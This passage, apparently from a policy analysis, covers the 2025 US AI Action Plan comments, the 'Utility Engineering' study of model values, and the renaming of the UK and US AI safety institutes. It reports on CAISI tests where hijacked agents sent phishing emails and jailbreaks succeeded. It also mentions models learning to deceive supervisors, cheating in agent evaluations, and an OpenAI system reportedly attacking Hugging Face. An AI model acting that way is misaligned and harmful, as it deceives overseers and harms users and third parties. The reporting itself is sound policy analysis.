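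Even so, the group touched on speech. It named radicalisation and incitement among the harms that foreign users of American computing power might cause. It also listed election integrity among the things the administration must protect, but none of the three recommendations that follow is about elections. And it proposed that US AISI work with CISA, the cybersecurity agency that Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee had accused of turning into a censor. That proposal might have worried an official who shared their view more than a paragraph on bias would have.

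### The Future of Life Institute adopts "ideological bias"

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, took the opposite course. Its chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, wrote *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025). He had advised John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, for 20 years and had investigated technology companies for the Senate Commerce Committee. The comment opens with that biography and a statement that Elon Musk had funded the institute's first grants and still advised it. AE Studio had wanted more genuine conservatives to do this work, and Van Beek had spent most of his career with a leading Republican.

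Van Beek first asks Trump to protect the presidency. He argues that an uncontrollable AI, or a rival authority equipped with advanced AI, could take power away from the president. He wants a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves, and mandatory off-switches that halt a misbehaving system until a person restarts it. For the most capable systems, he proposes a dead-man's switch, which shuts the system down unless someone keeps it running. Safety advocates often make these proposals, but he gives the president a personal reason to accept them. In the passage on antitrust, he says the administration can safeguard innovation, competition "and itself" by acting against dominant technology firms.

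The antitrust argument is in tension with the moratorium. Van Beek says that a market controlled by a few companies raises the risk of losing power to an AI. But he doesn't address the possibility that three companies would be easier to stop than thirty, or the fact that firms under more competitive pressure have less time for safety tests.

Under his second heading, on AI "free from ideological agendas", he first proposes a ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion. He notes that in order 14179, Trump called for AI systems without ideological bias or engineered social agendas. He also says that research shows models have biased values, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence. He argues that a model with both biased values and superhuman persuasion could move public opinion in ways people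 would struggle to notice or resist. He therefore wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate such systems, Congress to let the agency fine their developers, and the government to eventually ban them.

The order gives this less support than Van Beek claims. He calls the phrase about social agendas a mandate, but Trump stated it as an aim and gave the FTC no task. Van Beek also conflates the direction in which a model pushes people with how hard it can push. A heavily biased model does little damage if nobody believes it, while a superhuman persuader with no political bias would be dangerous to anyone whose opponent used it. A ban on persuasion deals with persuasive power, but Trump had complained about bias, which he could address by asking for a more neutral model.

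The proposal also gives the FTC power over speech, since the agency would use compulsory demands for information to find out whether a model manipulates public opinion. Three months earlier, House Republicans had warned about officials having this kind of leverage over what AI systems tell people. Van Beek asked for it in the name of neutrality, but a later president could appoint commissioners who define manipulation differently.

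Van Beek does something similar with whistleblowers. Safety advocates usually want to protect an employee who reports that a company has ignored a dangerous test result. Van Beek's heading says the programme should encourage AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and he says people should report systems that promote such bias, as well as loss of control and negligence. An engineer could then go to the government because a model did not properly refuse to help with pathogens, or because she thought her employer had trained it to be too progressive. The second kind of complaint is easier to make because it requires no laboratory evidence, and it would regularly give officials information about the politics of private companies' products.

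Van Beek also asks for a council of religious representatives, led by the White House Faith Office and OSTP, and for protection against anti-religious bias. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division would monitor compliance with constitutional protections of religious freedom. These requests are AI ethics and fairness work applied to a different group. They suggest that adoption may sometimes keep catastrophic risk and bias together while changing whose complaints count.

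### The "Utility Engineering" study

Van Beek bases his claim that models have biased values on research he attributes to "xAI and Scale AI advisor Dan Hendrycks". xAI is Musk's AI company. Hendrycks is the last of eleven authors on the paper, which lists his affiliation as the Center for AI Safety, an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk. Van Beek probably chose the job title deliberately, since his comment was addressed to Trump's White House.

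In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have preferences that fit together or merely repeat scattered opinions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or the gift of a kayak. They asked 23 models which event in a pair they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

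If a model prefers x to y and y to z, a coherent set of preferences requires it to prefer x to z. The researchers found that violations became rarer as models grew, and fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest. They then gave each event a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Since models don't always answer the same way, each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

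P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Here Φ turns the gap between the two means into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. The researchers fitted these numbers to part of a model's choices and checked how well the fit predicted the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which the researchers took as evidence that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

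The part closest to Van Beek's concern covers 150 US policy proposals on subjects such as health care and immigration. Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' utilities with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages. A plot of the main differences showed left and right clearly separated and most models close together, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. The researchers used another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to answer for the politicians, so the comparison depends on how accurately it represents their views.

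A different finding drew more criticism. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such a figure, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which the two utilities are equal. If both countries have the same slope a, that ratio is e raised to the power of (b for Japan − b for America)/a. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.69 higher for Japan. One Japanese life is then worth two American lives if the slope is 1, and ten if the slope is 0.3. A low slope means that the model hardly responds to how many people survive, so a striking exchange rate may come from only a mild preference between countries.

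Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of nationalities. They asked GPT-4o about pairs from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the original study, but on a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

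That result shows that "GPT-4o values Japanese lives more" is too simple a description, but the preference may still be real. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and a company can train a model to answer a sensitive question politely without changing which options it favors when it has to choose. Khan and colleagues say their work should not be read as proof that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. Their test also concerned nationality, so it has little bearing on the political finding, on which Van Beek's case depends more.

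Later work supports the finding that models' preferences are coherent but casts doubt on the precise exchange rates. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, including 92% of those about policy. But Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that the answers depend on the model's task. They gave five models the same choices in a neutral setting and while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of preferences stayed the same, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

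It is also uncertain how much the preferences affect what models do. In the original study, the largest models named their highest-ranked option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The 2026 replication reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's decisions under uncertainty predict its later actions substantially better than stated preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues mainly relied on.

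Van Beek's claim that AI systems show significant biases is therefore a fair, if slightly overconfident, summary of what the researchers reported. The study gives much less support to the ban, because the researchers didn't measure whether any model tries to change people's minds or succeeds. For that half of the argument, Van Beek has only a prediction that Altman posted on Twitter in 2023, and Altman has an interest in making his products sound powerful.

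The researchers did not find an *engineered* agenda either. They suspect that models converge on similar values because their training data overlap, which would mean that nobody chose the result. That is a good reason to treat political slant as a question of control, since a developer who can't say why a model favours one policy may not know what else it favours. Van Beek could have made that argument, but he borrowed Trump's phrase, which implies that somebody introduced the bias on purpose.

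As a remedy, the researchers also trained a small model to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members drawn from census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%, and it moved away from the political cluster. However, language models had also simulated the citizens, so the trained model may have learned their slant from the answers.

### Anthropic, the Center for AI Policy and New America

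Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, summarised comments from companies and think tanks. According to its summary, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, discussed only security and economics. Anthropic warned that new systems were moving towards capabilities that could help someone make biological or cyber weapons, and it asked for rapid assessment of advanced models. It also asked the government to keep US AISI and give it statutory powers, and to stop smugglers taking advanced chips to China.

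Anthropic is concerned about AI's risks but also develops AI, and some of its requests would help its business. It asked for 50 gigawatts of extra power for the industry by 2027 and for a government-wide audit to find work that AI could assist. An official with Cruz's suspicions could point out that the same company was asking for safety tests, electricity and government customers. But its support for testing has some value as evidence, since the tests would apply to its own models.

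The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, also limited its requests to security. According to Just Security, it asked for a clear definition of frontier AI, so that national security rules would apply only to the riskiest models. It also wanted developers to be required to respond to realistic simulations of AI-driven attacks, including scenarios involving drones and hacking.

New America (2025), a Washington think tank, explicitly defended fairness. Its technology programmes wrote that calls for safety, fairness and accountability "are not about advancing politicized agendas". They argued that people at home and abroad will buy American AI only if they trust it, and will trust it only after rigorous evaluation for accuracy, bias and safety. They also cited Trump's 2020 order on the government's use of AI, in which he told agencies to protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

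New America asked the White House budget office to keep Biden's minimum safeguards for federal uses of AI. It mentioned in a list, without further comment, that these covered uses that restrict protected speech as well as decisions about jobs, mortgages and rentals. This was a better answer to the censorship charge than New America seems to have realised, because it gave Republicans worried about AI-powered censorship a reason to keep the safeguards.

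The rest of New America's comment would have made that Republican harder to persuade. New America said it was working for a future in which the planet flourishes, warned about global inequities, and criticised how Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was using Americans' data. It also defended US AISI and fairness together, when most safety advocates were trying to separate them. This was more candid than leaving fairness out, but it gave officials who disliked fairness work another reason to think the institute did too much of it.

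Commenters used similar facts about China to support opposite policies. Van Beek noted that Chinese researchers had built a military model on Meta's freely available Llama, and concluded that the government should control exports of the most dangerous models, including open-source ones. New America cited DeepSeek to argue that America should release more open models, because otherwise the rest of the world would build on Chinese ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted tighter control of chips and cloud computing, but it also warned that China had assembled top researchers in its own safety body and that America had to stay ahead in reliability. This argument resembles AE Studio's case for winning the race by making AI safe, but adds a specific Chinese competitor.

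### The Action Plan of July 2025

The administration published the plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. It set out more than 90 actions for federal agencies. By then the Commerce Department had renamed US AISI as CAISI, and the plan gave CAISI much of the testing work.

| Request and who made it | What the plan provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A federal institute that tests models for weapons risks (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Anthropic, New America) | CAISI to assess leading models for cyber and CBRN risks together with their developers | Granted, but without the legal powers Anthropic wanted |
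| Stronger screening of DNA orders (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen orders and customers, and suppliers to share data on suspicious customers | Granted |
| Support for research on reliable AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | A programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA | Granted |
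| Tracking of AI's effect on jobs (Van Beek, Anthropic) | Studies by the Labor Department and the statistical agencies | Granted |
| Chips that can report their location (Van Beek) | Agencies to explore location checks on advanced chips | Partly granted |
| Reporting of AI incidents (Van Beek, Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Better federal response to incidents, and sharing of known vulnerabilities | Partly granted |
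| Weapons safeguards as a condition of federal contracts (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | No such condition | Refused |
| Protection for whistleblowers (Van Beek, Americans for Responsible Innovation) | No programme | Refused |
| A moratorium, mandatory off-switches and a ban on superhuman persuasion (Van Beek) | None of these | Refused |
| Limits on the release of the most dangerous open models (Van Beek) | Encouragement of open models | Refused |

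After Vance's speech in Paris, safety advocates had reason to be pleased that the administration had accepted in writing both that AI could help people make pathogens and that the government should test for this. But the measures it granted put little burden on developers, and it adopted no request that would have stopped a company from building or releasing a model.

Many others also supported testing for weapons risks. Just Security reports that Google, the Center for a New American Security (a defence think tank) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology all wanted the government to work with companies to evaluate and reduce these risks. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" US AISI as a single point of contact between companies and the government. The Center for Data Innovation, which complained elsewhere that officials think only about risk, wanted to keep the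 institute but refocus it. Because the largest companies and the defence establishment were on the same side as safety advocates, it is impossible to say that the advocates' support was decisive. Several of the same organisations also wanted databases of AI incidents or vulnerabilities, and most of the comments that Just Security summarised called for a stronger export-control bureau.

Safety groups have a stronger claim to credit for the plan's DNA screening provision, because Just Security's thematic summary doesn't attribute that request to any company. But the provision may also have come from Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous biological research, which had already told OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework. Many Republicans blamed such research for Covid-19 and wanted tighter control of laboratories for reasons unrelated to AI.

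On the research programme, the administration explained in the plan that developers often can't say why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. AE Studio had reported that the same fact alarmed Republicans. The plan also closely follows Dean Ball's idea of narrowing safety research to control. Ball joined OSTP in April 2025 and helped draft the plan. Having a sympathetic official in the White House probably mattered more than any single public comment.

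The administration's priorities were clearest in its approach to federal contracts. Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed that the government use its power as a customer to demand safeguards against weapons. The administration decided to use that power to demand models free of ideological bias instead. The group had also asked Trump to keep Biden's rule limiting exports of AI chips country by country, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it was scrapping the rule.

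Van Beek got nothing for the requests he had tied to ideology, while his plainer ones about jobs and chips did better. The framing may not explain the difference, since a ban on persuasive models is a much larger demand than a study of employment. It is fairer to compare groups that asked for nearly the same thing in different terms. Neither Van Beek, who talked about social agendas, nor Americans for Responsible Innovation, which didn't, got a whistleblower programme. Americans for Responsible Innovation also left fairness out of its request on testing, while New America defended it, and both saw the institute survive under a new name. New America may have benefited from the other groups' requests, because officials who ignored its case for fairness could still act on the security case.

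## Britain and the United States rename their AI safety institutes

The American and British institutes had both dropped the word "safety" from their names by the time the Action Plan gave CAISI its testing work in July 2025. Britain made the change in February, in the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, and the United States followed in June. Both governments kept the tests for weapons risks that safety advocates cared about most and moved away from work on discrimination. But the British minister presented the change as a better name for the same work, and the American commerce secretary as an end to censorship.

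### The British institute's remit in 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched UK AISI in November 2023. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI completely.

That month the UK government gave Parliament a fuller plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which divided the institute's early evaluations into four areas: misuse by criminals and attackers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. The second area covered biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy, manipulation, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. The institute might also develop tools to check training data for bias, and ways to reduce the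 "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants.

The institute had little power over any of this. It was not a regulator, it would not certify a system as safe, and it had no say in whether a company released a model. A developer whose chatbot did badly on a bias test would have faced only an unfavourable finding.

Ministers argued that only governments can run national security tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. That is a good reason for a state institute to specialise in pathogens and cyberattacks, but it doesn't apply to bias, which universities and charities can study. Ministers also observed that most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. That problem applies equally to tests for discrimination and bioweapons.

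### Kyle's announcement in Munich

In February 2025 Britain's Labour government joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. Three days after Vance's speech at the summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that UK AISI would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

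In the same release Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Taken literally, Hogarth's claim doesn't fit the 2023 plan, which included effects on society as one of its four areas. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had also looked at how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. Hogarth may still be right that most of the effort went to security, since Meyer gives no figures for spending or staff.

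The reference to freedom of speech is odder, because none of the four areas covered it. The nearest subjects were disinformation and persuasion. It was mainly American Republicans who accused AI safety bodies of policing speech, so Kyle's department was denying a charge that came largely from another country. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets the new name as part of a move to align with Washington's priorities, and Meyer thought the same at the time. The timing supports this interpretation, but it is an inference, because no minister had admitted that motive.

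On 24 February Kyle (2025) gave his own reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but he cited no evidence. He said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that a system is safe and does what it should) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing remedies for bias and discrimination. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

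The letter addressed loss of control, which the press release had not mentioned. Meyer had concluded from the omission that the institute no longer seemed to be concerned with AI "running amok". Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks would come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He said the country must not ignore this possibility.

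In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament made the same day, Kyle (2025) called the institute critical to that task and said its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". This disavowal by a government makes bias testing sound like ruling on opinions. Some bias testing is close to that, such as testing a chatbot's remarks about immigration. But British law already defines unlawful discrimination, and checking whether a recruitment model rejects more women than equally qualified men does not involve ruling on anyone's opinions.

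### The objection that security is narrower than safety

The 2023 plan had said UK AISI would build on work on social effects by groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, Michael Birtwistle, complained that the government had explicitly cut bias from UK AISI's scope. He mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Kyle and Birtwistle both appealed to public opinion, but they disagreed about whether people want their government to concentrate on attackers or also to check the software that makes decisions about the public.

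UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Birtwistle also saw a move away from "safety" towards "national security". Security work usually starts with an adversary, such as a terrorist or a foreign spy. Safety work also covers harm that nobody intends, such as a benefits agency's software wrongly accusing poor families of fraud, or a model learning in training to deceive the people who supervise it. So the narrower word threatens part of the catastrophic-risk agenda along with the fairness agenda. To keep loss of control in the institute's work, Kyle had to add that some risks come from the models themselves, which the new name does not suggest.

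Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, told The Independent he was worried that if the government withdrew from questions about the data companies use to train models, it would leave the most powerful internet platforms to decide them.

Khlaaf, a critic of the industry, partly welcomed the change in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, written for a research group that mostly studies the power of technology companies. She argued that the most advanced models endanger national security when armed forces use them, because the models are open to cyberattack and an adversary can extract sensitive training data. She was glad that UK AISI might investigate this with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. But she feared that superficial checks would lead to the approval of systems that weren't ready, and she wanted the evaluators insulated from partnerships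 with industry. The press release gave her some grounds for concern, since it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, and a government that hopes to rely on a company's product has a reason not to find serious faults in it.

Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, agreed with Birtwistle that the institute was too narrow but proposed a different remedy, an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. Her organisation, the Center for Data Innovation, favours faster adoption of the technology. She thought ministers had instead reinforced a narrow focus on risk.

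### What UK AISI has done since

The institute's later work is a better test of the claim of continuity than the statements of February 2025.

| Area in the 2023 plan | Statements of February 2025 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and attackers | Kept, with a new criminal misuse team | Partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Strength of safeguards | Not discussed separately | Vulnerabilities found in new models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
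| Loss of control | Missing from the press release, included in Kyle's letter | The Alignment Project |
| Effects on society | Bias and freedom of speech excluded | Research on persuasion with Oxford |

In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The fund is evidence against Meyer's worry, because an institute that dealt only with criminals and hostile states would have little reason to pay for such research.

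UK AISI's research on persuasion with Oxford University is harder to classify. The 2023 plan put persuasion under both misuse and effects on society, because a hostile state can use a persuasive model for propaganda and a company can use one to sell things. So ministers could drop bias as a research topic while their scientists kept studying how AI changes people's minds. Researchers can measure how far an AI system shifts opinions without deciding which opinions are neutral.

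Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change therefore holds up well for three of the four areas and for part of the fourth. The commitment to test for bias and discrimination disappeared, though nobody can say how much of that testing the institute would otherwise have done.

UK AISI has also gained influence. By July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director had come from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. OpenAI and Anthropic both credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their new models. Transformer adds that it supplies evidence to regulators but has no regulatory powers itself. Its ties to the security services probably helped, but so did money and staff, so the new name doesn't fully explain its greater influence.

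### The American institute from Paris to the March agreement

Under Biden, US AISI's leaders were comfortable with the word "safety". When the institute made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", as NIST reported. By February 2025 the institute was absent from the American delegation to Paris and faced cuts at home. Fortune (2025) described the administration as "gutting" it and noted that this would conflict with the stated views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and its work on AI at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

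The institute survived, and in March it changed the cooperative research agreement that outside scientists in its consortium sign with the government. Wired obtained the new text, and EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* reprinted its report. The institute removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills expected of members. It also asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which repeats the aims of Trump's January order almost word for word. The agreement no longer mentioned tools for tracing the origin of content or labelling AI-made content.

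The earlier agreement had encouraged members to find and fix biased behaviour relating to gender, race, age and wealth, according to B&T's *Trump Wants America First AI*. The new agreement called for one working group to produce testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position". An anonymous researcher at the institute told Wired they feared that algorithms that discriminate by race or income would harm ordinary users.

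Here a government did what is called adoption when advocates do it. Officials kept the subject of bias in the agreement but changed whose complaints it covered. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological*, called the change short-sighted and argued that bias in AI is a matter for science. Her case is strongest for decisions about people. A researcher can compare how often a lending model wrongly rejects black and white applicants. There are several reasonable ways to define fairness, but each gives a result that others can check. To measure ideological bias, a researcher also has to decide what a neutral answer would be.

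The March agreement is better evidence of what the administration wanted than of what scientists then did, since a member could sign it and continue the same research under another description. By April, the demand to remove "ideological bias" had begun to reach NIST's own staff as well as its outside partners. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported questions about how Republican priorities might shape the study of powerful systems at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

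Conservative groups outside the government were making the same complaint. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal organisation, was looking for evidence of censorship at US AISI while safety advocates were asking Trump to preserve the institute's tests. On 7 March, it asked the Commerce Department for documents from US AISI and its consortium that contained "misinformation", "disinformation" or "harmful bias" (ADF, 2025). The request covered January 2023 to the day Trump took office. It also included words beginning with "homogeniz", probably because NIST's generative AI profile listed harmful bias together with homogenisation.

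### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to use that name, and that a draft press release gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Axios added that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by Musk's Department of Government Efficiency earlier in the year. On 3 June, Lutnick announced a different name that left out "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

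US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Safety advocates had chosen to base their case on national security, and Lutnick, the cabinet secretary responsible, was now describing it as a cover for censorship.

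Lutnick gave no example. He is very unlikely to have meant anything US AISI had forced on a company, since its testing agreements were voluntary. He may have been thinking of the overlap between security duties and bias tests in Biden's order. His complaint also resembles the Senate Commerce Committee's account of CISA as a security agency that had turned to policing speech. Either way, he treated an appeal to national security as suspect.

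Lutnick then gave CAISI a list of security tasks. It would lead unclassified evaluations of models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in the systems of America's adversaries, work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" because he promised both to apply national security standards and to free innovators from them. FedScoop described CAISI's main role as "more or less the same".

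Safety advocates could accept most of the list, and the tests for cyberattacks and pathogens were close to what Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for in March. But loss of control was missing, as it had been from Kyle's press release, and Lutnick did not write a letter restoring it. The word "demonstrable" may also have discouraged work on loss of control, since much of the case for taking it seriously rested on forecasts. The staff didn't drop the subject entirely. A year later Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was still head of AI safety at CAISI, according to Transformer, and the centre's research blog covered cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

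### Testing Chinese models for party propaganda

Lutnick's statement did not mention bias, but within four months CAISI was measuring the political content of chatbots' answers. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, alongside four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that the Action Plan had called for tests of whether Chinese models follow the state's narratives.

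Most of the evaluation covered ability and security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, phrasing overtly malicious requests to get around safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

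In the political part of the evaluation, CAISI's staff asked the models what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls "politically sensitive questions" and counted how often the answers repeated false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. That ratio can sound more alarming than the underlying rates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the party's misleading claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

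CAISI found a larger difference between languages when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* scores a model by the average percentage of party talking points that its answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as the most censored DeepSeek model, but 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. These scores suggest that an English-speaking user would encounter little of the censorship. They are not comparable with the earlier scores because CAISI had since enlarged its set of questions.

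This was a federal agency judging which political statements by a chatbot are misleading, which is close to what House Republicans had warned about in "Censorship's Next Frontier". CAISI was measuring another government's censorship, though, and in these two evaluations it used American models only for comparison. It published its results and ordered no company to change a model. But it needed a list of false narratives, which someone in the government had to draw up, and a later administration could compile a similar list for domestic politics. NIST's 2024 entry on "information integrity" was voluntary advice on a similar subject, and for the Republicans who objected to it, the difference that mattered was probably whose speech the government was examining.

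### CAISI's standing in late 2026

CAISI lost two directors in 2026, although its testing continued. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports, and the director of NIST became acting head. In May the Commerce Department removed an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website.

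In June, administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this account to people familiar with the matter. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model testing. A national security memorandum published around the same time discussed AI threats and named security officials but left out CAISI. OpenAI defended the centre in talks with the administration.

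Few advocates seem to have expected this drawback of the security framing. As a civilian agency, CAISI could publish its findings for researchers and the public. Once officials accepted that advanced models were a matter of national security, security officials had a strong claim to take charge, and they had less reason to publish. The loss was not inevitable, since Britain had put its institute close to the intelligence services without silencing it. But in Washington several officials were competing for control of the issue, and no law protected CAISI.

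CAISI also had no power over companies or the rest of the government, and no company or official had a legal duty to act on its results. According to Transformer, it was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It appears to have tested the technology days before Anthropic's model went offline, with little effect on the decision. It was equally marginal when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

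CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year was $10 million, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The United States builds most of the leading models but spends far less than Britain on testing them. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times the staff, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of the British figure.

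Congress took more interest. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force on AI, to establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year. Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported that amount. Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, told the committee in July that CAISI could use more resources, partly because private companies pay experts much more.

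The vote contrasts with the hearing of July 2024, when Cruz mocked a similar bill. A narrower remit and a name without "safety" may have made the centre easier for Republicans to support. They may also have changed their minds because models had become much more powerful. OpenAI's disclosure that its own system had attacked the AI company Hugging Face can't explain the vote, because it came a month later.

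On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed almost the same tasks as Lutnick had set out in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The latest assessment listed there was of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June.

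By November the staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House had meanwhile created a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to make recommendations. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards among the force's subjects, and CAISI already worked on all three.

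### Whether safety advocates wanted the new names

In Britain, neither Kyle nor Hogarth credited any outside group with the idea. Ball and Askonas had discussed "AI security" as a name for research on controlling AI two months earlier, but they were two Americans discussing American politics, and nothing connects their conversation to Kyle. Hogarth welcomed the change, as the institute's chair could be expected to. Among outsiders, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closest to welcoming it. In the press release he said his company would keep working with the "UK AI Security Institute" to ensure "secure deployment". He was also announcing an agreement with the British government that day, so he had good reason to use its vocabulary.

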